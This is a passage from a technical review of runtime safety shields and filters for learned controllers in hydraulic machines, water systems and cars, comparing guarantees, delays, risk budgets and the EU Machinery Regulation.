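pressure × (gas volume)^1.3 = constant

This formula leaves out external temperature changes, such as those caused by a warm factory. If the gas warms from 20 °C to 30 °C at constant volume, its pressure rises by 3.4%, and the controller calculates a gas volume that is about 2.5% too small. An accumulator that can hold 25.1 litres of oil has at least 18 litres of gas when it contains 7 litres of oil. The controller therefore overestimates the oil by more than 0.4 litres, about seven times the reading error in the proofs. This error is dangerous because the shield would allow the pump to stop with too little oil. Recalibrating the formula regularly or adding a temperature sensor would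 help, and a wider margin could cover the remaining error but would keep the oil volume higher.

A change in the production cycle is the most serious problem. Cassez and colleagues assume the controller is given the cycle in advance, and they leave errors in the timing of the machine's demand to future work. Suppose the shield's clock shows 12 seconds and the accumulator holds 5 litres. The shield allows the pump to stop because the machine should be idle at that point in the cycle. If the machine is running two seconds late, peak demand is just beginning. The machine then needs up to 5.2 litres before the pump can restart, more than the accumulator holds.

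A signal from the machine at the start of each cycle would keep the clocks from drifting apart, but it would not prevent a delay within a cycle. A monitor could compare the measured draw with the expected pattern and switch to the two-point controller when they differ. HYDAC's Smart controller has a similar fallback, triggered by pressure. But in this example, switching controllers could not restart the pump any sooner, because the lockout applies to every controller. To be safe against a peak at an unknown time, the accumulator must already hold 10.1 litres when the pump stops. This loses some of the saving gained by relying on the peak's expected time.

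A different product may need an entirely new pattern. Hermanns and colleagues give cycle lengths from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, and the longest is 15 times the length of the cycle in the experiments. If the number of cells and the computing time grow in proportion to cycle length, a shield for a five-minute cycle would have about 16 million cells and take between 8 and 81 hours to compute. The Smart controller, by contrast, learns a new pattern by observing a single cycle under two-point control. The two-point controller with a moderately lower ceiling might therefore suit a factory that often changes its products, provided that engineers know the largest draw any product can cause.

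### From simulation to the machine

None of the three studies reports running a controller on the real machine. *Case Studies* (Bohnenkamp, Hermanns and colleagues, 2010) describes synthesis, verification and simulation for the HYDAC case, and says that the product was not yet on the market. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the evaluation and implementation of their controllers were under consideration. Brorholt and colleagues trained and tested their controllers in simulation.

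The 2009 comparison used HYDAC's own simulation models of its controllers, which makes it more realistic than a test against baselines the researchers had invented. But the simulated circuit had the same constant pump output and the same bound on the draw as the proof, so the simulation could not test those assumptions. The Smart controller already samples the pressure every 10 milliseconds. A few weeks of such data from a working machine, with a flow meter to check the calculated volumes, would show how often the draw leaves its band of 0.1 litres per second and how far the peaks move within the cycle.

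## Excavators, cranes and presses with learned hydraulic control

Engineers could compute a shield for the accumulator circuit because its work cycle was known and the volume of oil in the accumulator followed from a simple balance of flows. An excavator uses the same kind of circuit to move an arm with several cylinders, but its behaviour is much harder to model. In most excavators, a computer controls the flow of oil indirectly, by sending a current to a small pilot valve, which shifts a larger valve that lets oil into the cylinder.

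*Towards RL-Based Hydraulic Excavator Automation* (Egli and Hutter, 2020) lists several reasons why an excavator's response to commands is hard to predict. Each valve has a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement. The delay can reach 0.7 seconds, depending on the cylinder. The response changes with oil temperature, and the cylinders share one pump, so each one's speed depends on what the others are doing. Wear and manufacturing tolerances make even two machines of the same type behave differently. Which effects matter also varies between machines. *Reinforcement Learning-based Virtual Fixtures for Teleoperation of Hydraulic Construction Machine* (2023) reports a total delay of 0.55 seconds but insignificant coupling between joints on its machine.

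A neural network can learn these effects from recordings of commands and movements, which is especially useful where engineers cannot install many sensors. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (Leiva, Canales and colleagues, 2026) covers rock breakers for mines that forbid physical changes to the machines. Its controller, trained on 68 minutes of a person operating a mini-excavator, placed the excavator's hammer within 12 cm of the target using only joint angles and a few fixed command levels.

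The same features make a shield hard to compute. Commands already sent take effect after a delay, so the arm's position and speed do not determine what it will do next. The excavator model in *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 0.6 seconds of history for four joints, or 188 numbers. A grid with only two cells per number would have about 4 × 10^56 cells. A shield also needs a limit on the worst that can happen, whereas a learned model predicts what will probably happen. Published shields for such machines seem to be very rare, and the machines' developers mostly rely on simpler limits.

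### Excavator arms

Egli and Hutter recorded two hours of data on a 12-tonne excavator and trained a network to predict how its joints would move. Using this network as a simulator, they trained a controller by reinforcement learning in about an hour. The controller then ran on the real machine, which they believed was a first for a full-size excavator. The shovel followed circles with an average error of 7.8 cm, compared with 1.4 cm for a hand-tuned controller. The learned controller always lagged behind the moving target because it received only the target's position, not its speed.

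Nothing checked the network's commands before they reached the valves. In training, an episode ended with a penalty of 1 if a joint exceeded its limit or the arm hit itself or the ground. That was more than a perfect ten-second episode could earn, which was at most 0.75. The penalty seems to have worked, because the learned controller avoided a joint limit that the hand-tuned one ran into.

Later controllers were more accurate and needed less data. Egli and Hutter reported in *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms* (2022) that their next version beat a commercial grading controller that experts had tuned by hand. Canales and colleagues trained their controller directly on an 11.5-tonne excavator, without a prior simulator. The errors below are the shovel's distance from its intended position at each moment, but the test paths differed.

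| Controller | Data from the machine | Average error | Largest error | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egli and Hutter, 2020 | 120 min | 7.8 cm | 13.5 cm | 22 cm/s |
| Egli and Hutter, 2022 | 100 min | 2.8 cm | 6.7 cm | 53 cm/s |
| Canales and colleagues, 2026 | 20 min | 2.7 cm | 16.3 cm | 137 cm/s |
| Canales and colleagues, 2026 | 60 min | 2.0 cm | 9.9 cm | 82 cm/s |

For safety, the largest error matters more than the average, because a designer who must keep the shovel out of an area has to set the boundary back by at least the largest error. The largest error has not improved in the same way as the average, partly because the newer controller moves faster. When timing doesn't matter, the newer controller does better. On long paths, at up to 180 cm/s, the shovel strayed from the path by 0.7 cm on average and 4 cm at most.

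Learning on the machine means that an untrained controller moves a real arm. Canales and colleagues began with two minutes of random but bounded movements. After that, the controller compared thousands of possible command sequences 25 times a second, using a model that they updated after every ten movements. Two devices limited its commands:

- A joint-limit barrier removed any part of a command that would push a joint out of its permitted range.
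- A cap held valve commands to 50% of the maximum at first and rose by 10 percentage points after each batch of ten movements.

At about six seconds per movement, the cap would disappear after roughly five minutes. The arm still strayed far from its path after three minutes and followed it more closely after ten, so the cap applied only during the roughest part of the learning. Joint speed was limited only by a penalty in the planning. Canales and colleagues leave collision avoidance and explicit safety constraints to future work.

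Excavators can also work precisely without learned control. Werner, Eyschen and colleagues (2026), in *High Precision Hydraulic Excavator Control for Heavy-Duty Grading*, calibrated a conventional model of the hydraulics in about 20 minutes. Their controller levelled soil with a typical error of 1.8 cm, compared with 4.7 cm for a commercial system. In their preliminary tests on lighter cuts, a learned controller had reduced the error only to about 6 cm. Their planner also requires every plan to stay within the joint limits, which is easier to do with an explicit model.

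### Stopping a cylinder before its end stop

A piston that reaches the end of its cylinder at speed can damage the machine. It keeps moving after the computer sends the command to stop, so a filter can limit its speed with a simple rule:

allowed speed = (remaining stroke − margin) / (delay + stopping time)

Suppose the delay is 0.55 seconds, the piston then needs 0.25 seconds to stop, and the designer wants a margin of 2 cm. With 30 cm of stroke left, the allowed speed is 28 / 0.8 = 35 cm/s. If the filter commands a stop at that moment, the piston travels about 19 cm during the delay and at most 9 cm while stopping, which leaves the 2 cm margin.

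| Remaining stroke | Allowed speed, 0.55 s delay | Allowed speed, 0.7 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 60 cm/s | 51 cm/s |
| 30 cm | 35 cm/s | 29 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 8 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 3.8 cm/s | 3.2 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 0 | 0 |

The designer has to use the longest possible delay. If cold oil lengthened the delay from 0.55 to 0.7 seconds, a piston moving at 35 cm/s would travel another 5 cm before it began to slow, which is more than the whole margin.

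Always sending the highest speed the formula allows would slow the piston gradually but too late, because the piston would respond to a speed calculated 0.55 seconds earlier, when more stroke was left. Starting from 35 cm/s with 30 cm to go, it would hit the end at about 17 cm/s, even if it followed each delayed command perfectly. The filter can avoid this by first subtracting the distance the piston will travel under commands already sent from the remaining stroke, then dividing the result by the stopping time alone.

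If two cylinders together demand more oil than their shared pump delivers, both move more slowly than commanded. When one stops, the other can speed up without any new command. The filter should therefore check the commanded speed as well as the measured one.

### Cranes and loaders

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the network a smaller task. In *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing*, Sideris, Bessai and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose where a forestry crane should grasp in a pile of about 200 logs. They trained it on 11,366 successful simulated grasps, then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning. Once the network has chosen a target, a conventional program moves the crane through a fixed sequence, and a PLC controls the joints.

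The network scores the points a camera has measured, and the software removes those outside a box around the log rack before picking the best one. This filter is a simple pre-shield. A second limit works like a post-shield and keeps the target depth from going below the rack's floor.

In field trials on three piles, the network trained only by imitation moved 93.8% of the logs to the trailer, compared with 80.4% for a hand-written rule. However, in 13 of its 70 attempts, it targeted the rack itself or camera noise. All 13 targets were inside the box, which limits where the crane may reach regardless of what is there. If someone climbed into the rack, the box would not stop the network from targeting that spot.

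Stopping the machine is not always a safe fallback. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, used about 1.8 hours of data to train controllers that swing a five-tonne loader up onto its front wheels and drive it while it balances. Cutting the commands during this manoeuvre dropped the machine hard onto its rear wheels. They therefore trained a separate controller to land it softly, so the safe fallback also depended on a neural network.

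The safeguards for the tests were mostly mechanical. A bar at the back kept the loader from tipping backwards, and extra wheels on the bucket protected the arm if the loader tipped forwards. A physical switch enabled the autonomous mode. Lorentz and colleagues left the bar and the extra wheels out of the simulation so that the controller could not learn to rely on them.

The loader swung up successfully in 34 of 37 attempts. In the other three, all with the arm at its highest position, it fell forwards onto the bucket. That position was outside the range used in training, and the controller could not observe it. A monitor could have prevented the manoeuvre from starting with the arm that high. This check needs no model of the hydraulics, and the machine already had a sensor on its arm.

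### Force control on a test bench

A press has to control force as well as position. Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) studied force control in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, using a small test bench where one cylinder pushes against a stiff spring. Their network adjusts the gains of a conventional controller, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors. Badly chosen gains can make the cylinder oscillate violently, so the researchers put a filter between this controller and the valve.

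The filter is related to a control barrier function, but it requires the force error to shrink instead of keeping the state inside a safe region. With V as a weighted measure of the squared error, the condition is

rate of change of V ≤ −2λV

The filter makes the smallest change to the valve current that satisfies the stability condition. With λ = 0.1, the error has to shrink by only about 10% a second, so the filter rarely changes the commands of a controller that already works. A second neural network, trained on stable and unstable simulated runs, supplies the weights in V, so meeting the condition suggests that the system is stable but doesn't prove it.

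With random gains, the bench was unstable without the filter and stable with it. However, the published figures seem to mean that the condition failed in 75% of time steps before correction and in 37.5% afterwards. When one of the gains exceeded 100, the filter could not prevent instability, perhaps because of sensor noise or because the filter ran only 100 times a second. Maitan and colleagues therefore limited that gain to 90 during training, which they already knew to be stable with the other gain at its highest permitted value. This fixed limit probably contributed a good deal to safety, although they report that the filter also reduced oscillations.

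Training on the bench improved fast movements but not slow ones. When the target force varied by 300 newtons twice a second, the typical error after training was 11.3 newtons, compared with 13.0 with fixed gains. At one cycle every two seconds, it was 5.5 newtons after training, compared with 3.3 with fixed gains.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The design closest to a Simplex architecture is in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Shahna and Mattila, 2025), which used a neural network to drive a heavy wheeled robot with hydraulic motors. A monitor compares the actual wheel speed with the target. If the difference exceeds one threshold, a less precise but more robust controller takes over for the rest of the operation. The robot shuts down if the difference exceeds another threshold.

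The system has been proven to remain stable as long as the disturbances stay within some finite bound, whose value need not be known. This is useful when nobody can model the hydraulics. But the monitor detects only poor tracking. If the planner sent the robot towards a wall and the wheels followed the command exactly, neither threshold would be crossed. Protection against collisions would need another monitor that measures the distance to obstacles.

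### The relief valve

Hydraulic machines also have a much older enforcer, the pressure-relief valve, which contains no software. A spring holds the valve shut. When the oil pressure exceeds a set value, it pushes the valve open and oil flows back to the tank. The valve works whatever command the controller sends, and it needs no prediction because opening it relieves the pressure almost at once.

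A pressure relief valve protects the pump, hoses and cylinders from bursting, but it does very little to protect people near the arm. A piston 10 cm across at 250 bar pushes with about 196,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 tonnes, and a valve set to 250 bar allows that full force. On Maitan's much smaller bench, the full supply pressure could produce about 3,200 newtons, more than ten times the force used in training. The valve also doesn't limit speed or position. An arm swinging through the air needs little pressure, so it can hit someone without the valve opening.

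Protecting people therefore requires other measures, such as fences, sensors that detect someone entering the work area, and emergency stops. An emergency stop has the same delays as the end-stop filter. If an arm moving at 180 cm/s needed 0.8 seconds to stop, it could travel up to 1.4 metres after someone pressed the button.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Its requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

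A European Parliament summary lists six categories of higher-risk products that an independent body must assess before sale. Two of these categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. The Regulation also requires machinery with self-evolving control to stay within its defined task and movement space, a safety property that a runtime enforcer could maintain.

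Whether the assessment rule applies depends on what the learned part does. A network that moves an excavator arm while conventional software enforces the joint limits does not itself ensure a safety function, so it would probably not trigger the rule. A filter like Maitan's, which relies on a learned measure of stability, might trigger the rule if a manufacturer used the filter to protect people. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to keep the enforcer conventional, as with water treatment under the AI Act.

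It is less clear when behaviour counts as self-evolving, because the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition (Cristal Standards, 2025). The excavator controller that updates its model after every ten movements seems a clear case. A network that stops learning before the machine is sold is harder to classify, and most of the controllers described here would be sold in that form.

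## What makes physical plants hard to shield: the cases compared

The nine systems in this table range from a water-treatment controller whose scans last milliseconds to a pond valve that moves once an hour.

| System | Must never happen | Control period | Disturbance bound | Enforcer | Fallback | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | gap below 5 m | 1 s | front car brakes at up to 2 m/s² | precomputed shield | a permitted acceleration | statistical (proved for a similar strategy) | simulation |
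| Checker for planned manoeuvres | collision caused by the car | about 0.2 s | any legal movement of other road users | reachable sets computed while driving | last verified manoeuvre | proved | real car on a track, recorded traffic |
| Production cars | unsafe trajectory | unpublished | mostly unpublished | separate checker or second driving system | second system's trajectory (Mobileye) | none published | public roads |
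| Stormwater pond | overflow | 1 h | about 21% more rain than expected | none, only a penalty in training | none | none | simulation |
| Mine reservoirs | overflow or running dry | 1 h (in the worked example) | largest inflow | pre-shield | a permitted pump setting | permissiveness proved, safe in all simulated scenarios | simulation |
| Drinking-water tanks (D-Town) | level outside 20% to 80% | 1 h | none | hand-written rules | pumps chosen by the rules | none | simulation |
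| Water-treatment PLC | forbidden sequence of commands | one scan (milliseconds) | none | edit automaton | safe command inserted before the scan ends | proved for commands, not for water levels | real chips, simulated plant |
| Oil pump | volume outside 4.9 to 25.1 litres | at least 2 s between switches | draw within 0.1 litres per second of the pattern | precomputed shield | a permitted pump setting | statistical (proved for fixed plans) | simulation |
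| Excavator arm | joint outside its range | 0.04 s | none | joint-limit barrier and command cap | reduced command | none | real 11.5-tonne machine |

Only the manoeuvre checker has both a proof about the physical plant and tests on a real one. The excavator ran on real hardware without a proof, and the precomputed shields have run only in simulation. Several difficulties help explain this gap, and researchers have at least a partial remedy for each.

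### The model is wrong or drifts

The simplest remedy for an inaccurate model is to widen the disturbance bound. A wider bound covers a small leak or a slightly weak pump, but it shrinks the safe set, and engineers have to know how large the error can be to choose the bound.

Engineers who have only measurements can compute a shield for a whole range of models. Suppose a valve has closed correctly in all 100 trials. The best single estimate of its failure rate is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit would be about 0.04%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate such an interval for every probability in the model. Their shield keeps the risk below its limit even for the worst values within these intervals. They prove that it is safe for the real system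 if the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the user chooses the confidence level for that condition.

No number of trials can prove that an event missing from the data is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which events are possible or that every possible event has at least a known minimum probability.

The tests covered a media-streaming problem, a grid world and versions of Pac-Man. Shields built from the best single estimates often broke the safety limit when data was scarce. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward, and with too few samples no robust shield existed. The evaluation used only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

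The method needs a lot of data for a physical plant. The researchers took up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. For a pond with 200 water levels and three valve settings, collecting 10,000 hourly samples of each combination would take almost 700 years. A simulator can produce the samples in minutes, but the intervals then describe the simulator rather than the pond.

Fewer measurements are needed if each one provides information about more than one state. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the plant's behaviour is a weighted combination of known features, so a measurement at one water level also helps to predict behaviour at others. They estimate a safe set from the data, with a margin for uncertainty. However, their guarantee covers a single calculation for a fixed set. A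 plant that wears out or silts up needs repeated updates to its shield, and they note that making these from the same data would need a further argument.

None of these methods protects against a change after the measurements. A monitor can check whether each new reading falls within the range the model predicted, but it can miss a fault that has not yet mattered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A controller may compensate for a weakening pump and follow its target closely until an emergency requires the pump's full output.

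### Violations between two checks

In the whole-number cruise-control model, the gap could dip by half a metre between two checks one second apart. Longer control periods allow larger dips.

In general, if the relative acceleration never exceeds a and the control period is T, the gap can fall below the lower of the two readings by at most

a · T² / 8

The relative acceleration of the two cars is at most 4 m/s², so with checks two seconds apart, the gap between them could dip by up to 4 × 2² / 8 = 2 metres between checks. It could fall to 4 metres between two readings of 6 metres, even though both readings satisfy the 5-metre minimum. With ten checks a second, the dip is at most half a centimetre, and a designer can add this amount to the minimum at each check. Another solution is to give the model a "violated" state that it can never leave, so that a violation between two checks still shows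 up at the next one.

A filter that waits until the plant reaches the edge of the safe set can also intervene too late, because the plant may cross the edge between two checks. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) uses a remedy similar to the one in Simplex, in which the filter switches earlier, in any state from which the plant could leave the safe set within one control period under the worst possible action and disturbance.

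Borquez simulated a small robot driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a controller that ignored them. Each row below shows 100 runs per filter. The last two columns give the median depth the robot reached inside an obstacle when it failed.

| Control period | Distance per period | Safe runs, original filter | Safe runs, earlier filter | Depth, original | Depth, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
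| 0.1 s | 3 cm | 11 | 67 | 16 mm | 8 mm |
| 0.2 s | 6 cm | 5 | 82 | 28 mm | 6 mm |
| 0.3 s | 9 cm | 6 | 85 | 36 mm | 16 mm |
| 0.4 s | 12 cm | 6 | 86 | 46 mm | 12 mm |

The earlier filter did much better but still failed in 14 to 33 of 100 runs, although the paper contains a proof that it is safe. The proof assumes that the fallback controller keeps the robot safe once it takes over. That holds if the fallback can change the steering continuously, but in the simulation it too had to hold each command for a full control period. The grid may also have contributed, since its points were 20 mm apart, more than the median depth of the remaining failures. Grid shields like the one for cruise control avoid the problem with the fallback because they simulate every action for a full control period.

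Real controllers also don't act at perfectly regular intervals. Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues, can handle this variation. They demonstrated this with a bouncing ball whose player acts at random intervals of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and the resulting shield differed slightly from the one for a fixed interval.

### Late measurements and slow computers

If measurements arrive late, a shield may allow an action that has already become unsafe. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) computed shields that plan for the longest expected delay in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. If the latest measurement is three steps old, the shield combines it with the three actions chosen since then to work out which states the plant could now be in. It allows a new action only if the plant can stay safe from all of those states, even though later measurements will also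 be late.

A car's own movements are easy to reconstruct because the shield has a record of its recent commands. Most of the uncertainty comes from other people. In the researchers' model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step, so after three steps the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer than the measurement shows.

The shields were tested in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver program. At a junction of two roads, the positions and speeds of two cars gave about 1.1 million states. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 seconds for two and 167 seconds for three. The car avoided a collision in every scenario tested. With longer delays, the car braked earlier and the shield switched on and off several times during a single approach, because the shield allowed for worst cases that mostly did not happen.

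Each extra step of delay multiplied the computing time by about 3.5. An excavator that makes 25 decisions a second with a 0.7-second delay is 18 steps behind. If computing time kept growing at that rate, computing even the junction shield for an 18-step delay would take more than 700 years. Longer steps would mean fewer steps of delay, but they would also leave more time for violations between checks.

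*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which extends the theory of delayed shields, describes an initial phase in which no measurement has arrived and the controller can use only its own past actions. A plant with slow sensors should therefore start well inside its safe set.

The enforcer's own computation can also cause delay. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a filter for a robot took more than four times its 50-millisecond budget. The simulation was paused until the filter finished, but a real robot cannot be paused this way. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a predictive filter for a real four-legged robot that ran on an external computer. Each calculation took about 200 milliseconds with a planning horizon of six steps and about 400 with eight, though the longer horizon allowed gentler corrections. These delays were tolerable because the filter only chose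 where the robot should put its feet, while other software kept it stable.

*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) includes computing time in the safety condition. The filter starts calculating a new command early enough that the current command stays safe until the new one takes effect. In a simulated spacecraft approach, it needed fewer calculations than a filter that ran at fixed intervals with a margin for delay. The proof covers only linear systems, so it would not apply to most hydraulic arms.

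### When no action is safe

Sometimes the safe set is empty from the start. Könighofer and colleagues write that the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements, if possible. For example, a storm of 30 mm in three hours makes the 20-hectare pond overflow from any starting level, so no shield can prevent overflow. A shield could exist if the permit allowed up to 1,000 m³ to spill in such a storm. The extra 5 mm of rain compared with the 25 mm storm amounts to exactly 1,000 m³, so the pond would have to start at 26 cm or lower, the same limit as for the 25 mm storm with no spill.

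A warning is useful when people have time to act on it. The 30 mm storm would overflow even an empty pond, but only after about 2 hours and 45 minutes, which is long enough to close a road or move parked cars. The Uber car in Tempe predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

A plant can also leave its safe set during operation, or the model can have gaps. The pedestrian shield by Cano Córdoba and colleagues occasionally reached states with no permitted action because of rounding errors in its model, although the car never broke the safety rule. Designers therefore need a ranking of unsafe actions as well as a list of safe ones. The ranking should measure the harm itself, such as the volume spilled or the speed of impact, because the probability of a violation is the same for every action once a violation is certain. The fallback also needs its own safety analysis because it can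 cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

### Limiting risk when absolute safety is out of reach

Valves stick and sensors fail, though rarely. A shield designed on the assumption that they could fail at any moment would block almost every action, so designers may accept a small probability of a safety violation. This can also help the controller learn. In a test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind. It learned faster and earned higher rewards with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash over 20 steps than with a shield that allowed no risk or with no shield.

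Risk is difficult to limit because it adds up. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that makes four decisions. Each time, it can take a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1, and the total probability of failure must not exceed 0.1. A shield that judges each step afresh will allow the first risky action, because the controller could choose only safe actions afterwards and stay within the limit. If the system survives, the same reasoning applies at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. A controller that takes all four risks fails with probability

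1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

which is more than three times the limit.

The obvious repair is a risk budget that the shield carries from step to step. The shields by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work this way. In this example, they would allow a risky action only if

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (budget left after surviving) ≤ present budget

With a budget of 0.1, the first risky action uses up the whole budget, so the shield blocks the others. With a budget of 0.2, the system has 0.111 left after surviving the first risky action and 0.012 after the second, so the shield allows two, with a total risk of 0.19. If measurements showed only that the failure probability was between 0.08 and 0.12, the robust version would allow no risky action on a budget of 0.1.

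Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, divide the budget among the steps in advance. An even split of 0.1 over four steps gives 0.025 each, so their shield would block every risky action in this example. For a system that runs indefinitely, the allowances must shrink over time so that they add up to the limit, and a pump that ran for years would eventually have almost no allowance at each step.

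Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a risk limit for every controller and leave every acceptable controller alone. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with a given probability.)

Their proof uses a small example in which a plant is equally likely to be in situation 1 or situation 2. Each situation offers a safe action and one that certainly causes a violation, and the probability of a violation must not exceed 50%. A controller that would choose the bad action in only one situation meets this limit, but one that would choose it in both has a risk of 100%. When a controller proposes the bad action in situation 1, the shield has no information about what that controller would have done in situation 2. If the shield blocks the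 action, it may interfere with an acceptable controller, but if it allows the bad action in both situations, a controller that chooses it in both will exceed the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield is safe and excludes no safe strategy. The results are compatible because their controller must divide its risk budget between the possible next states before one of them occurs at random. In the example, it would have to assign the whole budget to one of the two situations or split it between them.

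Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from a log of the controller's earlier proposals. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add proposals to the allowed list one at a time, each with the history that led to it. A proposal stays only if the riskiest controller that the list permits would still meet the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful one would need later. A second version builds the list during operation but can change it only between runs, since Heck and colleagues show that updating it during a run can let unsafe controllers through.

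The next table shows their results for one controller in a simulated drone delivery, with a risk limit of 20%.

| Shield | Risk of violation | Controller's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allows no avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Judges each step separately | 24% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

The shield that judged each step separately made no difference, since the controller's risk was 24% with or without it. The two new shields kept to the limit and allowed about 2.6 and 3.2 times as many choices as the strictest shield.

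These shields need more computing power. The version built during operation answered about 700 queries a second in this test, compared with 2,700 for the strictest shield, and used over 400 MB of memory instead of about 2 MB. It is fast enough for any pond but needs too much memory for a small industrial controller. Most of the log-based shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. That is 11 hours of cruise control at one decision a second, but more than four and a half years of hourly decisions at a pond, so the pond's log would have to come from a simulator.

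For a plant that never stops, the designer also has to decide what period counts as one run. Limiting the chance of a violation to 0.1% a day still allows a 31% chance of at least one violation over a year.

### Too many cells for a small computer

The number of cells in a grid shield grows exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks. The oil-pump shield had 1.1 million cells. Adding the oil's temperature in 20 steps would raise this to 22 million. If computing time grew in proportion, the longest calculation would take about four and a half days instead of 5 hours and 23 minutes. *Physical AI* notes that approximations can avoid this growth but may weaken the guarantee.

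Compression lets a finished shield fit into a small computer. Neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions, so Brorholt and colleagues merge them into larger boxes. Their algorithm starts from one cell and extends it in one direction after another. An extension is valid if all the cells in the enlarged box permit the same actions, the box does not overlap a finished one, and it does not cut another box in two. The last condition keeps the number of boxes from rising. The resulting decision tree permits exactly the same actions as the original grid.

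Merging cells into boxes reduced the bouncing ball's shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 boxes in 53 seconds. A shield for a voltage converter shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 boxes, and one for a simple water tank from 168 to 24. With energy and velocity as coordinates, the ball's shield took 5 seconds to compute instead of 218, and merging left 79 boxes. Merging cannot make a shield safer than the original grid. Brorholt and colleagues checked that grid with 10,000 random runs per model and found no violations, which shows with 99% confidence that at least 99.47% of runs are safe.

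Uppaal Coshy also lets users reduce the number of cells by leaving out quantities that do not affect safety, but it sets each omitted quantity to its starting value in every simulation. This is harmless for a running total of costs. But if someone left out the time since the oil pump last switched, the tool would assume the pump could restart equally soon from every state. The resulting shield could allow the pump to stop with far too little oil.

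### Replacing a number

A shield that blocks "pump on" can only replace it with "pump off", but one that blocks a chlorine dose of 2 mg per litre has to choose another number. According to *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), earlier shields handled this badly because they worked with true-or-false statements, and the combination they chose might not correspond to any number.

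One example is an engine whose mixture of air and fuel must stay close to a target. The error must be below 0.2 in one operating mode and below 0.02 in another. Suppose the error is 0.3 in the second mode. An ordinary shield changes the truth of as few statements as possible, so it makes "below 0.02" true and leaves "below 0.2" false. This is impossible, because any number below 0.02 is also below 0.2.

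Wu and colleagues identify such contradictions when they compute the shield. They remove impossible corrections from the shield's options. They also remove impossible errors from the list it must be able to correct, which gives it more freedom. While the system runs, a solver finds a number that satisfies the chosen statements.

Several values may be safe but not equally good. When the chlorine concentration in the water-treatment example is 0.95 mg per litre, any dose from 0 to about 1.47 keeps it below 1 for the next hour, but a dose of 0 would stop disinfection. Wu and colleagues prefer a value that continues the recent trend. If the last three doses were 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3, the shield would predict 1.35, confirm that it is permitted and use it. The slower solver runs only if the predicted dose is not permitted. Following the trend also avoids sudden jumps that could wear out a pump or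 valve.

The shield depends only on the rules, not on a model of the plant. This makes it easy to attach to any controller, but as with the PLC enforcer, the guarantee covers signals rather than physical quantities. For example, an engine computer can directly set the amount of fuel but not the resulting mixture. Someone still has to work out which commands keep the physical quantity within its limits, allowing for sensor noise.

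### How roads, water and hydraulics differ

A car's enforcer must act within a fraction of a second, while a pond or mine controller can take minutes to calculate and still have time to consult a person. The slower, more elaborate probabilistic shields therefore suit water systems best, though researchers have mostly tested them on drones and games. Hydraulic machines are nearly as fast as cars, and their delays take up much of the available time.

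Models vary in quality as much within each sector as between sectors. Engineers can easily predict how a car will brake, but not where a pedestrian will step next. Water levels follow from a simple balance of flows, but predictions for a pond are only as good as the rain forecast, and pressure and chlorine are harder to model. In hydraulics, the oil in an accumulator obeys almost the same balance as the water in a tank, while an excavator's arm is so hard to model that engineers often train a neural network to predict its movements.

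A car can usually stop, although a stationary car on a fast road is still in danger. Most hydraulic machines can stop too, with exceptions such as the loader balancing on two wheels. Ponds and mines have no equivalent safe state because water keeps flowing in. Their safety depends on spare storage and strong pumps, which engineers have to provide before any software runs. Car safety depends much more on recognising danger in time, and a checker that shares its sensors with the learned controller may fail at the same moment.

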